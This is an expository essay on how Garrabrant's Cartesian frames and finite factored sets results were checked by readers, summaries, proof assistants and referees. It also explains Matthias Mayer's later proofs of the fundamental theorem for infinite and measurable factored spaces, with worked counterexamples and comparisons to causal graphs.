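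One reader also made a suggestion about the uniform distribution on four elements, which factored sets handle badly. The reader compared the problem to eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning. If two of them have the same eigenvalue, every direction in the plane they span is also an eigenvector, so there is no reason to prefer one pair of axes. The comparison is a good one because a four-element set has three factorizations, each made of two ways of splitting it in half, and the uniform distribution is a product distribution on all three, so the probabilities don't favor any of them. The reader thought that something fundamental might need recasting, perhaps in the way that mathematicians replace single eigenvectors with the whole space they span.

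### Summaries and worked examples

Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, summarized both frameworks. His summary of Cartesian frames is more useful for judging what a summary can check, because he explained how he prepared it.

Shah deliberately used an example that nobody would call an agent. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the environment "chooses" whether the ice sheets melt:

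| | Ice melts | Ice stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Trap sunlight** | Hot | Neutral |
| **Don't trap it** | Neutral | Cool |

The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral by trapping sunlight, and can prevent a hot world by not trapping it. Shah is right that the atmosphere controls nothing, because both rows contain "Neutral", just as all the rows share a world in Garrabrant's meteor example. If the worlds specified sunlight and ice separately, the rows would have no world in common, and the atmosphere would control whether sunlight is trapped.

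He also argued informally that several definitions of observation agree for facts that are either true or false. In his account, the environment must fully control the fact. Each definition takes the agent apart in a way that works only under that condition, then puts it back together with every conditional policy included. He had worked out these arguments largely by himself. "For the most part I didn't even read the proofs", he wrote, adding that his reconstructions shouldn't be as convincing as the proofs.

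If a careful reader can rebuild the reasons for a theorem, the theorem is probably close to true. But an informal reconstruction would not expose an error as detailed as the one in Garrabrant's proof about tensors, where he confused an environment option with the world it produces. Shah left out the general definition of a subagent because he found it unintuitive, so his summary doesn't test that part. Another comment made what its writer called a loose attempt to rederive most of the properties from the rows and columns of the matrix, which was closer to a check but still informal.

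For factored sets, Shah posted a draft under the talk and asked someone to check his section on orthogonality for mistakes. He warned that he had taken more liberty than usual with the interpretation and that Garrabrant might disagree. An answer would have shown whether Shah had understood the definition, and a reader could have given one without looking at the polynomials. The finished newsletter appeared on 8 September 2021, three weeks after the proof, and its LessWrong copy has no comments.

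Other people wrote examples and introductions:

| Date | Author | Subject | Connection with Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 July 2021 | Daniel Filan | Two examples of conditional orthogonality | Questioned him at the talk and interviewed him for AXRP |
| 19 March 2022 | Thomas Kehrenberg | Toy examples of factored sets | None known |
| 11 December 2022 | Magdalena Wache | Illustrated introduction | Later co-wrote *Factored space models* with him |
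| 23 January and 3 February 2024 | J Bostock | From factored sets to Bayes nets, Pearl's graphs with probabilities attached | None known |

Filan's examples came out a few days before Garrabrant's own post on conditional orthogonality and six weeks before the proof of the fundamental theorem, so they can't be a check of that proof. They do test the definition, because an absurd answer in a simple case would show that something had gone wrong. Toy examples in general test only the definition, unless the writer also works out the probabilities and compares the two sides of the theorem. Even then, one example covers a single choice of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$.

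Wache's introduction drew 35 comments, more than Garrabrant's six posts combined. It brought the framework to many more readers, some of whom presumably went on to read the proofs. Bostock's posts go from factored sets to graphs. Garrabrant said he believed graphs could be converted to factored sets, but he didn't prove it.

### What the rewrite for philosophers checked

*Cartesian Frames* had readers from outside the alignment forums. It thanks 21 people, including seven of the eight thanked in the factored-set paper, as well as Brian Skyrms, Simon Huttegger, Jeffrey Barrett and other philosophers. A research group on formal social epistemology at the University of California, Irvine, also discussed the paper. Irvine was Herrmann's university, so these were colleagues of an author, but they had no obvious stake in MIRI's program. Again, it's unclear from the acknowledgments whether anyone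 checked the proofs.

The mathematics in the paper is mostly about subagents. It includes no theorems about observation or time, so comments on the drafts can't have tested those parts of the theory. It does include several definitions of subagents, with written-out proofs that the definitions are equivalent, which makes this part of the theory much easier for an outsider to check than a list of results marked "Trivial".

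Three of the definitions say when the agent of $C = (A, E, \cdot)$ is a subagent of the agent of $D = (B, F, \star)$:

- **Currying.** $C$ is equivalent to the frame of a team member. The member and the rest of the team together select one of $D$'s options, and $D$'s environment then responds.
- **Covering.** For every column $e$ of $C$, there is a morphism $(g, h)$ from $C$ to $D$ and a column $f$ of $D$ with $h(f) = e$.
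- **Categorical.** Every morphism from $C$ to the frame $\bot$, whose agent simply picks the world, can be split into a morphism from $C$ to $D$ followed by one from $D$ to $\bot$.

The most interesting step gets from the second definition to the first. It needs a "rest of the team", and the proof uses the morphisms from $C$ to $D$ themselves as the other members' options. Suppose the member picks $a$, the others pick $(g, h)$ and the environment picks $f$. The team then takes the option $g(a)$, and the resulting world is

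$$g(a) \star f = a \cdot h(f)$$

by the definition of a morphism. So each column of the team member's frame is a copy of some column of $C$, and the covering condition guarantees that every column of $C$ appears. Merging the duplicates gives $C$, apart from any duplicates it already had.

The main result, the decomposition theorem, states that $C_0$ is a subagent of $C_1$ exactly when there is a frame $C_2$ such that $C_0$ is a multiplicative subagent of $C_2$ and $C_2$ is an additive subagent of $C_1$. Suppose a company can paint its office any of five colors. The sales manager chooses warm or cool and the finance manager chooses light or dark, and their choices can produce only four of the colors. One can describe the sales manager's position in two stages. First the company commits to those four colors, and then the two managers divide the choice between them.

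The printed proof covers only one direction, from the subagent to the two stages. The converse is easy because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent, as the paper shows separately. A referee might have asked for a sentence explaining this.

A referee might also have questioned Claim 35, that externalizing is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Externalizing moves one of the agent's choices into the environment. The paper explains the claim informally but doesn't prove it, and the claim as printed doesn't quite make sense. Externalizing is defined using a partition of the agent's options, but the claim uses a partition of the environment's options. Correcting that still leaves a problem, because externalizing replaces the agent's options with new ones, which the old partition doesn't divide.

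For example, an agent that chooses two bits has four options. After it externalizes the first bit, its options are the four rules for choosing the second bit given the first. The partition of the old options into "first bit 0" and "first bit 1" is not a partition of these rules. The claim becomes true if the agent externalizes a fact about the world instead of a partition of a particular set of options. After the first round, the environment has fixed the first bit in every column, so the second round has nothing left to externalize. The paper's intuition is therefore sound, but three authors and 21 named readers missed the error in the statement.

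### Proof assistants

In the earliest formal work, a reader reported under one of the Cartesian frames posts that they had encoded its example of a Chu space in Avalog, an experimental automated theorem prover. The reader called the result very basic and suggested that Avalog might later check some proofs about frames. Avalog had not checked any of Garrabrant's theorems at that point.

Two other efforts were more ambitious. One reader was formalising the Cartesian frames results when they asked Garrabrant about finite frames, and Kumar was working on factored sets in HOL. Neither named a theorem that a proof assistant had accepted, and Kumar mentioned his work almost three months before Garrabrant posted the proof of the fundamental theorem.

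Kumar had found the false claim about controllables in the Cartesian frames posts, and he is thanked in both papers. His connection to the work would matter less for a machine-checked proof than for an ordinary reading.

The ten references in Garrabrant's paper include no formal proof of the fundamental theorem, and no title under the LessWrong tag mentions one. A finished proof in HOL, Lean, Isabelle or Coq could still exist, since people usually keep such proofs in code repositories, which neither list is meant to cover.

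The theorem would be a sensible one to formalize in Lean, because Lean's mathematical library already includes unique factorization for polynomials in several variables. Most of the work would be in formalizing the mixtures and the sets of factors.

### Referees and later users

Neither arXiv paper names a journal or conference, or thanks anonymous referees. Authors usually add such thanks after refereeing, so a journal may still have considered the work later or published it under another title. Readers currently have no refereed version to cite as evidence for the fundamental theorem.

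LessWrong uses some journal terms in other senses. Its moderators "curated" the talk, meaning they recommended it to all readers, and wrote in their notice that the framework improved on Pearl's "to the best of my understanding". The talk also has one "review", the site's term for a comment in its annual vote on older posts. Both are judgments of how valuable a post is. One reader, looking back after a year or two, wrote that they still thought mostly in Pearl's diagrams and weren't sure why, though a dislike of combinatorics might be part of it. This is some evidence of how far the framework had caught on, but not of whether the theorem is true.

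Other researchers' use of a theorem can be a check on it if their own results depend on it. At least one later paper, *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers*, builds its model of simulated agents on Cartesian frames and extends the two-dimensional matrix to any number of dimensions. But it mainly uses the definition of a frame, so an error in the theorems about observation could go unnoticed there.

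LessWrong readers showed their interest in factored sets mostly by asking questions. In November 2021 a reader asked whether the framework helps with updating everyday beliefs. In March 2022 Chris van Merwijk asked what corresponds to Pearl's "do" operator, which represents setting a variable by intervention, and in January 2023 David Reber asked about learning variables from raw data. All three were asking what the framework could do for them, which didn't require relying on the fundamental theorem. The work that builds directly on the theorem, including its extension to measurable spaces and the 2024 paper on factored space models, comes from Mayer, Garrabrant and their co-authors.

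## Later proofs: infinite spaces and factored space models

In August 2021 the fundamental theorem had one proof, which covered only finite sets. Matthias Mayer has since found a different proof that extends to infinite sets, and he published it in three stages. A forum post in November 2023 covers infinite sets with finitely many factors. Two papers followed in December 2024. One, written with Garrabrant and others, covers finite sets, and the other, by Mayer alone, covers any number of factors. All three share one central idea, so they count as one new proof.

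### First attempts at infinite sets

Garrabrant's proof fails for infinite sets because an event with infinitely many elements has no characteristic polynomial. Diffractor tried to get around this three weeks after the proof appeared, in *Countably Factored Spaces* (2021). It allows infinitely many factors but covers only compact metrizable spaces, where one can measure distance and every infinite sequence has a subsequence that converges. It also allows only partitions that respect limits.

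These restrictions exclude both of the infinite examples that had troubled Garrabrant. One partitions infinite strings of bits by whether they contain finitely many 1s. Strings with finitely many 1s can converge to a string with infinitely many, so this partition doesn't respect limits. The other partitions the strings by whether they are all 0s, and strings that contain a 1 can converge to the all-0 string. With these restrictions, Diffractor could keep every important definition, but wrote that one direction of the theorem "gets really dang hard and I gave up on it".

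Mayer's first post on the subject, *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* (2023), extended the framework to arbitrary measure spaces, but only without conditioning. That case is relatively easy because two variables that depend on separate independent factors are independent even when the factors have infinitely many values. Conditioning on $Z = z$ is harder when every value $z$ has probability zero.

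### Mayer's counterexample

In the finite theory, a set of factors can generate a variable within an event only if the event is a kind of rectangle, with those factors on one side and the rest on the other. In October 2023 Mayer showed that the obvious extension to infinite sets, requiring each event $Z = z$ to be a rectangle, doesn't work.

His example has two factors, $x$ and $y$. Each is a number in $[0, 1]$ or in $[2, 3]$, so the point $(x, y)$ lies in one of four unit squares. The variable $Z$ takes values $(a, b)$ in a unit square, and each value occurs at exactly four points, one in each of the four squares:

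$$(a, b), \quad (g, b), \quad (a, k), \quad (g, k),$$

where $g = 2 + ab + (1-b)a^2$ and $k = 2 + ab + (1-a)b^2$. If $Z$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, for example, then $x$ is either 0.5 or 2.375, and so is $y$. All four combinations can occur, so the event is a rectangle. The finite definition would make $x$ and $y$ orthogonal given $Z$.

Now suppose that $(x, y)$ is uniformly distributed over the four squares. To find the probabilities of the four points given $Z$, take a tiny disc around $(0.5, 0.5)$ and compare the areas of the patches where $Z$ falls in that disc. Relative to the patch around $(a, b)$, the areas of the other three are

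$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial a} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial k}{\partial b} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial a}\frac{\partial k}{\partial b} - \frac{\partial g}{\partial b}\frac{\partial k}{\partial a} = 1 - \frac{1}{16} = \frac{15}{16}.$$

| | $x = 0.5$ | $x = 2.375$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y = 0.5$ | 16/63 | 16/63 |
| $y = 2.375$ | 16/63 | 15/63 |

Independence would require the two diagonals of the table to have equal products, but $16 \times 15$ is less than $16 \times 16$. So $x$ and $y$ are dependent given $Z$, and the same calculation shows dependence at every value in the interior of the square. Mayer puts two of the derivatives in the wrong order in his own check, which changes the numbers but not the conclusion.

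This can't happen in a finite set, because the probability of each corner of a rectangle is the product of the probabilities of its coordinates. Here each corner has probability zero, and how $Z$ stretches the space around it matters instead, but the list of possible points doesn't include this information.

The example also shows that a smallest generating set need not exist. For any value $z_0$, we can generate the variable $x$ from the factor $x$ alone when $Z = z_0$, and from both factors otherwise. This choice is valid in every product distribution, because if $z_0$ has probability zero, the choice there makes no difference, and if it has positive probability, the finite argument applies to its four points. Since $z_0$ was arbitrary, a smallest choice would have to use the factor $x$ alone at every value of $Z$, which fails under the uniform distribution.

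To solve this, Mayer decides in advance which events have probability zero, called *null sets*, and treats two choices of factors as the same if they differ only on a null set. He then needs to intersect only countably many generating choices, which is safe because the union of countably many null sets still has probability zero. Three days after the counterexample, he posted a proof that every variable has a conditional history in this sense, unique up to null sets. In the example, the history of $x$ given $Z$ contains both factors.

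### The theorem for measurable spaces

The new definition lets the set of factors $J$ vary with the value of $Z$. $J$ *generates* $X$ given $Z$ if both of these hold:

- Up to null sets, the factors in $J$ and the value of $Z$ determine $X$.
- The factors in $J$ are independent of the remaining factors given $Z$, in every product distribution with the chosen null sets.

The second condition requires independence instead of the rectangle that was supposed to guarantee it. As before, the history is the smallest generating $J$, and two variables are orthogonal given $Z$ if their histories are disjoint, apart from null sets.

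Mayer announced the theorem in *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces* (2023). For any measurable space with finitely many factors, orthogonality is equivalent to independence in all product distributions with the chosen null sets. A measurable space is a set with a collection of events that can have probabilities, so the theorem covers factors whose values are real numbers or almost anything else. Garrabrant had conjectured this extension in 2021.

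Because the definition now mentions independence, one direction of the theorem is nearly automatic. If $X$ depends only on $J$ given $Z$ and $Y$ only on the other factors, the second condition makes $X$ and $Y$ independent. The condition only needs to be checked for one distribution, so the definition is less circular than it looks. Any other product distribution with the same null sets comes from reweighting each factor separately. If the factors in $J$ are independent of the rest given $Z$, reweighting the two groups separately keeps them independent. Mayer hoped to find a criterion that doesn't refer to probabilities.

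For the other direction, he proves that the history consists of exactly the factors whose probabilities can affect the conditional probability of an event. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent in every distribution, no factor can affect both, so their histories are disjoint. The post describes this idea in words and links to a separate document for the mathematics. One reader welcomed the progress and asked for an example of a problem the theorem solves, but wrote "I don't quite understand what you did". The comment is therefore not evidence that anyone had checked the proof.

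### The new terms of December 2024

*Factored space models* returns to finite sets and restates the theory in the ordinary language of random variables. Mayer did most of this translation.

| 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Finite factored set $(S, B)$ | Factored space $\Omega$, a product of finite sets $\Omega_i$ |
| Factor: a partition in $B$ | Factor: a set $\Omega_i$, with a background variable $U_i$ that gives its value |
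| Partition of $S$ | Random variable on $\Omega$ |
| $X$ is coarser than $Y$ | $X$ is a deterministic function of $Y$, or "derived from" it |
| Common refinement $X \vee Y$ | Joint variable $(X, Y)$ |
| Event $E$ splits along $C$ | $J$ disintegrates $C$ |
| History $h_F(X \mid E)$ | History $\mathcal{H}(X \mid C)$ |
| Conditional orthogonality | Structural independence |
| Before | Before, in "structural time" |
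| Distribution on $F$ | Distribution that factorizes over $\Omega$ |
| Model $(F, f)$ of the outcomes | Factored space model $(\Omega, O)$ of a distribution |

$C$, which denoted a set of factors in 2021, now denotes an event, and $\Omega$, which denoted the set of visible outcomes, now denotes the underlying product.

There are two small substantive changes. A factor may now have a single value, which the 2021 definition ruled out. A model must now reproduce a particular probability distribution, whereas Garrabrant's models had to fit a list of orthogonalities.

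Neither change affects the theorem. Given a finite factored set, let $\Omega_i$ be the set of parts of its $i$-th factor. Each element of $S$ then corresponds to one list of parts, because $B$ is a factorization. Partitions become variables, and the two definitions of history impose the same conditions. A proof of Theorem 6.2, the new version of the fundamental theorem, therefore also proves the 2021 version.

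### A proof by averaging

The new proof starts by replacing variables with events, and it doesn't use characteristic polynomials. The history of a variable is the union of the histories of its values, so it's enough to show, for any events $A$, $B$ and $C$, that $A$ and $B$ have disjoint histories given $C$ exactly when they are independent given $C$ in every distribution that factorizes over $\Omega$.

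If the histories are disjoint, independence follows much as in Garrabrant's proof, but the new proof uses rectangles instead of products of polynomials. Each of the four events is a rectangle, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its sides.

The two proofs differ in how they prove the other direction. A factor $i$ is *relevant* to $A$ given $C$ if changing only the probabilities within that factor can change $P(A \mid C)$. Suppose there are two independent bits, and the second is 1 with probability 0.4. Raising the first bit's chance of being 1 from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the probability that the bits match from 0.54 to 0.46, so the first bit is relevant to the match. It would have no effect if the second bit were fair, but the first bit is still relevant because a single pair of distributions is enough to make a factor relevant.

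Now suppose that $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$ in every distribution that factorizes. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two such distributions that differ only in factor $i$ and give $C$ positive probability. Their average $R = (P + Q)/2$ also factorizes, since only one factor varies. Let $w = P(C)/(P(C) + Q(C))$, which is the weight of $P$ in $R$ once $C$ is known. Independence in $P$ and $Q$ then gives

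$$
\begin{aligned}
&R(A \cap B \mid C) - R(A \mid C)\,R(B \mid C) \\
&\quad = w(1-w)\,\bigl[P(A \mid C) - Q(A \mid C)\bigr]\,\bigl[P(B \mid C) - Q(B \mid C)\bigr].
\end{aligned}
$$

The left side is zero because $A$ and $B$ are independent in $R$ too. Since $w$ is strictly between 0 and 1, at least one bracket is zero. Replacing $P$ with $Q$ therefore changes the probability of at most one of $A$ and $B$.

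The same formula applies to the bag of two bent coins. Given the coin, the tosses are independent, and each has probability 0.8 of heads with one coin and 0.2 with the other. Drawing a coin at random produces a dependence of $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.09$, which is the gap between 0.34 and 0.25 in the coin table.

The proof must also rule out that a factor $i$ is relevant to $A$ for some pairs of distributions and to $B$ for others. Suppose that moving from $P$ to $Q$ changes the probability of $A$. By continuity, so does moving between any two distributions that differ only in factor $i$ and are close enough to $P$ and $Q$ respectively. None of these moves can change the probability of $B$.

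Take any other pair $P'$ and $Q'$ that differ only in factor $i$, and slide gradually from the first pair to the second, with $\lambda$ running from 0 to 1. The quantity

$$\bigl[P^\lambda(B \mid C) - Q^\lambda(B \mid C)\bigr]\,P^\lambda(C)\,Q^\lambda(C)$$

is a polynomial in $\lambda$, because the last two terms clear the denominators of the conditional probabilities. It is zero for all small $\lambda$, which gives it infinitely many roots, so it is zero everywhere, including at $\lambda = 1$. Factor $i$ is therefore irrelevant to $B$ altogether, and no factor is relevant to both events.

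It remains to show that the relevant factors are exactly the history. A factor outside the history is clearly irrelevant, because its probabilities cancel when one divides $P(A \cap C)$ by $P(C)$. For the converse, let $K$ be the set of factors relevant to $A$ given $C$. If $K$ generates $A$ given $C$, it must contain the history, which is the smallest generating set. The argument goes like this:

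1. Changing several irrelevant factors at once doesn't change $P(A \mid C)$, since one can change them one at a time. Some care is needed to keep the probability of $C$ positive along the way.
2. Learning the values of the irrelevant factors is like changing their distribution to one that is certain of those values. So $A$ is independent of them given $C$.
3. Let $B$ be the event that the irrelevant factors have some particular values. By step 2, $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$ in every distribution, so no factor is relevant to both. The factors in $K$ are all relevant to $A$, which makes them irrelevant to $B$. Applying step 2 to $B$ shows that $B$ is independent of the factors in $K$ given $C$.
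4. The factors in $K$ are thus independent of the others given $C$. In a distribution where every outcome has positive probability, this means that every combination of $K$-values in $C$ occurs with every combination of the other values. So $C$ is a rectangle, as the definition of generation requires.
5. Take an outcome in both $A$ and $C$, and replace its values outside $K$ with those of another outcome in $C$. By step 4 the result is still in $C$. A distribution that is certain of the old outcome and one that is certain of the new outcome differ only in irrelevant factors, so they give $A$ the same probability, which is 1. The new outcome is therefore in $A$, and $K$ determines $A$ within $C$.

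This half of the proof takes thirteen lemmas and a corollary, one of which serves only as motivation. It is longer than Garrabrant's but needs less algebra. Garrabrant relied on unique factorization for polynomials in many variables, while the new proof needs only the fact that a nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots. A mistake in his Proposition 28 or in the harder direction of his Lemma 3, the most likely places for a serious error, would not affect the new proof. Both proofs use the same definition of history and the same argument that the intersection of two generating sets also generates, though the 2024 paper reproves the latter from scratch.

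The proof also helps explain the definition of conditional history, which Garrabrant had found hard to motivate in his talk. The conditional history of an event turns out to be the set of factors whose probabilities can affect it.

### Turning a causal graph into a factored space

Garrabrant had claimed without proof that causal graphs can be converted into factored sets in a way that preserves d-separation and the order in time. Mayer's July 2023 post claims to prove this for d-separation. It also defines interventions and shows that they give the same probabilities as in a causal graph, which answers the question Chris van Merwijk had asked the year before about Pearl's "do" operator. The joint paper omits interventions but gives a full construction and proofs for both d-separation and the order in time.

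The construction uses one factor for each node and each combination of values of its direct causes. For the chain from rain to wet ground to slippery ground, this gives five factors with two values each:

| Factor | What it settles |
|---|---|
| $r$ | Whether it rains |
| $w_0$ | Whether the ground is wet if it doesn't rain |
| $w_1$ | Whether the ground is wet if it rains |
| $s_0$ | Whether the ground is slippery if it is dry |
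| $s_1$ | Whether the ground is slippery if it is wet |

The first visible variable is $r$. Its value selects $w_0$ or $w_1$ as the second variable, whose value then selects $s_0$ or $s_1$ as the third. The space has $2^5 = 32$ elements, as in the version Garrabrant described to Daniel Filan. His version had three factors because it treated the whole rule for wetness as one factor with four values. Splitting the rule matches the graph more closely, because a distribution on the chain has five free probabilities, as do five binary factors, while Garrabrant's three factors have $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$.

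The history of a node consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors. Here rain has the history $\{r\}$, wetness has $\{r, w_0, w_1\}$, and slipperiness has all five factors. One node is therefore an ancestor of another exactly when the first is strictly before the second. This result, Proposition 5.6, settles the part of Garrabrant's claim that concerns time.

Proposition 5.5 states that two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third exactly when the corresponding variables are structurally independent given the third. The proof starts from the classical theorem that d-separation is equivalent to independence in every distribution compatible with the graph. By construction, these distributions over the nodes are the same as those induced by distributions that factorize over the factored space. Independence in all of them is equivalent to structural independence by Theorem 6.2.

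Lemma 5.3, a supporting result, is slightly too strong. It states that each distribution on the graph comes from exactly one distribution on the factored space, but sometimes there are many. For example, if it never rains, the probabilities for $w_1$ don't affect the distribution on the graph. The propositions still hold because they require only that at least one such distribution on the space exists, and one always does.

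The printed proofs don't establish the claim that the classical theorem about d-separation follows from the new one. The proof of Proposition 5.5 uses the classical theorem, so deriving the classical theorem from that proposition would be circular. Garrabrant, Mayer and their co-authors mention that one can also prove the proposition directly, without Theorem 6.2, but they don't give that proof. The printed results do show that the new theorem agrees with the old one wherever both apply and also covers variables that aren't nodes.

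### An average that no graph can represent

The stated purpose of *Factored space models* is to handle several levels of description at once. For example, the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, and the position of an object in a photograph is a function of the pixels. The paper uses an average as its main example of why this is difficult to do with graphs.

Let $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$ be a list of measurements, $Y$ their mean, and $Z = Y + N$ the mean plus some independent noise. One could think of several thermometers in a room and a display that shows their average imprecisely. Three facts hold:

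- Given the mean, the individual measurements say nothing more about the display, so $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$.
- Given the measurements, the mean is already known, so $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $X$.
- $Z$ depends on $X$ and $Y$ taken together.

No causal graph has exactly these independences. If $Z$ depends on $X$ and $Y$ together, a graph must have a path without colliders from $Z$ to $X$ or $Y$. If the path reaches $X$ first, the part from $Z$ to $X$ doesn't contain $Y$, so knowing $Y$ doesn't block it, and the graph doesn't imply that $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$. If the path reaches $Y$ first, the graph likewise doesn't imply that $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $X$.

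The general rule behind this is the *intersection axiom*. If $Z$ is separated from $X$ given $Y$, and from $Y$ given $X$, then $Z$ is separated from $X$ and $Y$ together. d-separation always satisfies this axiom for distinct nodes, but probabilistic independence can violate it when some combinations of values are impossible, as they are whenever one variable is a function of another.

A factored space with one factor per measurement and one for the noise can represent this example. Given $Y$, the history of $X$ contains only measurement factors, and that of $Z$ contains only the noise factor. Given $X$, the history of $Y$ is empty. Without conditioning, the histories of $X$ and $Z$ overlap in all the measurement factors. Structural independence therefore violates the intersection axiom in this example, as ordinary independence does.

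Proposition 5.8 states formally that factored spaces are more expressive than graphs. Any distribution with a faithful graph also has a factored space model that matches its independences, but the reverse can fail. The proof that it can fail uses a variable with the values 0, 1 and 2, the question whether that variable is positive, and the fact that no graph separates a node from itself. This is weaker than the example of the average, because a user of graphs could reply that nobody asks whether a node is separated from itself. The average is harder to dismiss because it involves only ordinary questions about three different variables.

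Graphs with deterministic nodes have their own criterion for independence, D-separation. Mayer explains in *A Theory of Structural Independence* that D-separation does not specify which functions determine those nodes. If a node is a function of two bits and that function ignores the second bit, D-separation can't use this fact. A factored space specifies the function, so it shows that the node is independent of the second bit.

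### Infinitely many factors

In November 2023 Mayer still lacked a theorem for infinitely many factors, because his solution to the counterexample depended on fixing the null sets. With infinitely many factors, product distributions rarely have the same null sets. For example, suppose one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 51%, and each is tossed infinitely many times. The event that the long-run share of heads is 51% has probability 0 for the first coin and 1 for the second, although the two are almost indistinguishable on any single toss. Mayer suggested that the simplest way to avoid the problem was to allow only variables with finite histories, though this would not cover continuous time.

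*A Theory of Structural Independence* goes further by allowing any number of factors, even uncountably many, and any variables that depend on them. Its theorem starts from a reference distribution in which the factors are independent. Two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are independent given it in every product distribution with the same null sets as the reference.

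"Every product distribution" therefore covers fewer distributions than in the finite case. If the reference is an infinite series of fair tosses, the 51% coin is excluded. A series in which the bias of the $n$-th toss shrinks like $1/n$ is allowed by a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, because the squares of these biases have a finite sum. Mayer suggests that later work could remove the reference distribution.

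With fair tosses as the reference, the new definition settles Garrabrant's two troublesome examples. The probability that a string is all 0s is zero, and so is the probability that it has finitely many 1s. The answer to each question is therefore certain up to null sets, so each question has an empty history and is independent of everything, including itself. Garrabrant had been reluctant to call the questions about all 0s and all 1s orthogonal, but they are orthogonal under the new definition because it ignores differences that have probability zero.

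He had also conjectured that only one of his three possible definitions for infinitely many factors could satisfy all five semigraphoid rules. Mayer's definition satisfies all five, though it differs slightly from each of the three because it depends on a choice of null sets. Four of the rules follow from the theorem, because independence obeys them in each distribution. The fifth, composition, holds because two generating sets together generate the joint variable.

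Uncountably many factors require a further adjustment. Suppose each number between 0 and 1 labels one factor, each factor's value is uniformly random in the same range, and we select the factor whose label equals the value of factor 0. The selection is never empty, but any given factor has probability zero of being selected, so the selection carries no information. Mayer therefore compares sets of factors one factor at a time, which makes this selection count as empty.

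The proof has the same structure as the finite one and uses the same formula for averaging two distributions. Moving gradually from one distribution to another no longer gives a polynomial in general, so Mayer instead shows that if one pair of distributions changes the probability of an event in some region, then such pairs exist arbitrarily close to every other pair. A limit argument can then extend the conclusion to all pairs.

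He also asks whether history could have been defined differently. He lists four requirements: the history given $Z$ should depend only on the value of $Z$, disjoint histories should correspond to independence in every allowed distribution, a more informative variable should have at least as large a history, and each factor should keep its own label. Without the last requirement, one could swap the factors' labels throughout and still meet the other three. History as he defines it is the largest that satisfies all four.

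### How independent the new proof is

The joint paper lists each person's contribution. Garrabrant conceived the framework and found the first proof. Mayer translated the framework and developed what the paper calls "the more elegant proof". Magdalena Wache wrote most of the text and worked out the relation to graphs. Leon Lang, of the University of Amsterdam, developed the exposition of the proof. Sam Eisenstat contributed earlier ideas and examples, and Holger Dell, of Goethe University Frankfurt and the IT University of Copenhagen, gave regular feedback and edited the paper in detail.

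Garrabrant, Wache, Mayer and Eisenstat all gave MIRI as an affiliation, so most of the authors were connected to the institute where the theorem began. The paper cites the 2021 proof without going through it, so it is not an independent check of that proof. It is still good evidence for the theorem, because someone else proved the same statement by a different method, and Garrabrant's name on the paper does not weaken the individual steps. The authors could share a misunderstanding of the definitions, but the agreement with d-separation makes that unlikely for variables that are nodes of a graph.

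Lang probably comes closest to an outside reader of the new proof. He had no listed affiliation with MIRI, and he must have followed the thirteen lemmas to write an exposition of them. Dell's detailed editing may also have included the mathematics. But both are co-authors, so neither is a reader who had no part in the work. The group also missed an overstatement in Lemma 5.3.

Mayer is the sole author of the general paper and submitted a version of it as a Master's thesis at the University of Bonn. Examiners would normally read a thesis closely and would have had no reason to favor the result, but their reports are not public. The April 2025 version still has slips that a careful referee would probably catch. In its summary of the finite theory, the definition of structural independence intersects the history of $X$ with itself instead of with that of $Y$, and a sentence about graphs swaps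 ancestors and descendants. The general definitions, which the proofs use, don't contain these mistakes.

In the bibliography of *A Theory of Structural Independence*, Mayer lists the joint paper as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*. The authors therefore sought review by specialists in the right field, but the entry doesn't show that the paper passed. The December 2024 version contains no journal name or acknowledgment of referees.

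Mayer announced the general paper on LessWrong in July 2025, and the post received two comments. As of July 2026, the site's *Finite Factored Sets* tag lists no later post with a new proof or extension of the theorem. The paper ends with an application to structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and independent noise. Mayer uses structural independence to find the direction of causation in a toy example.
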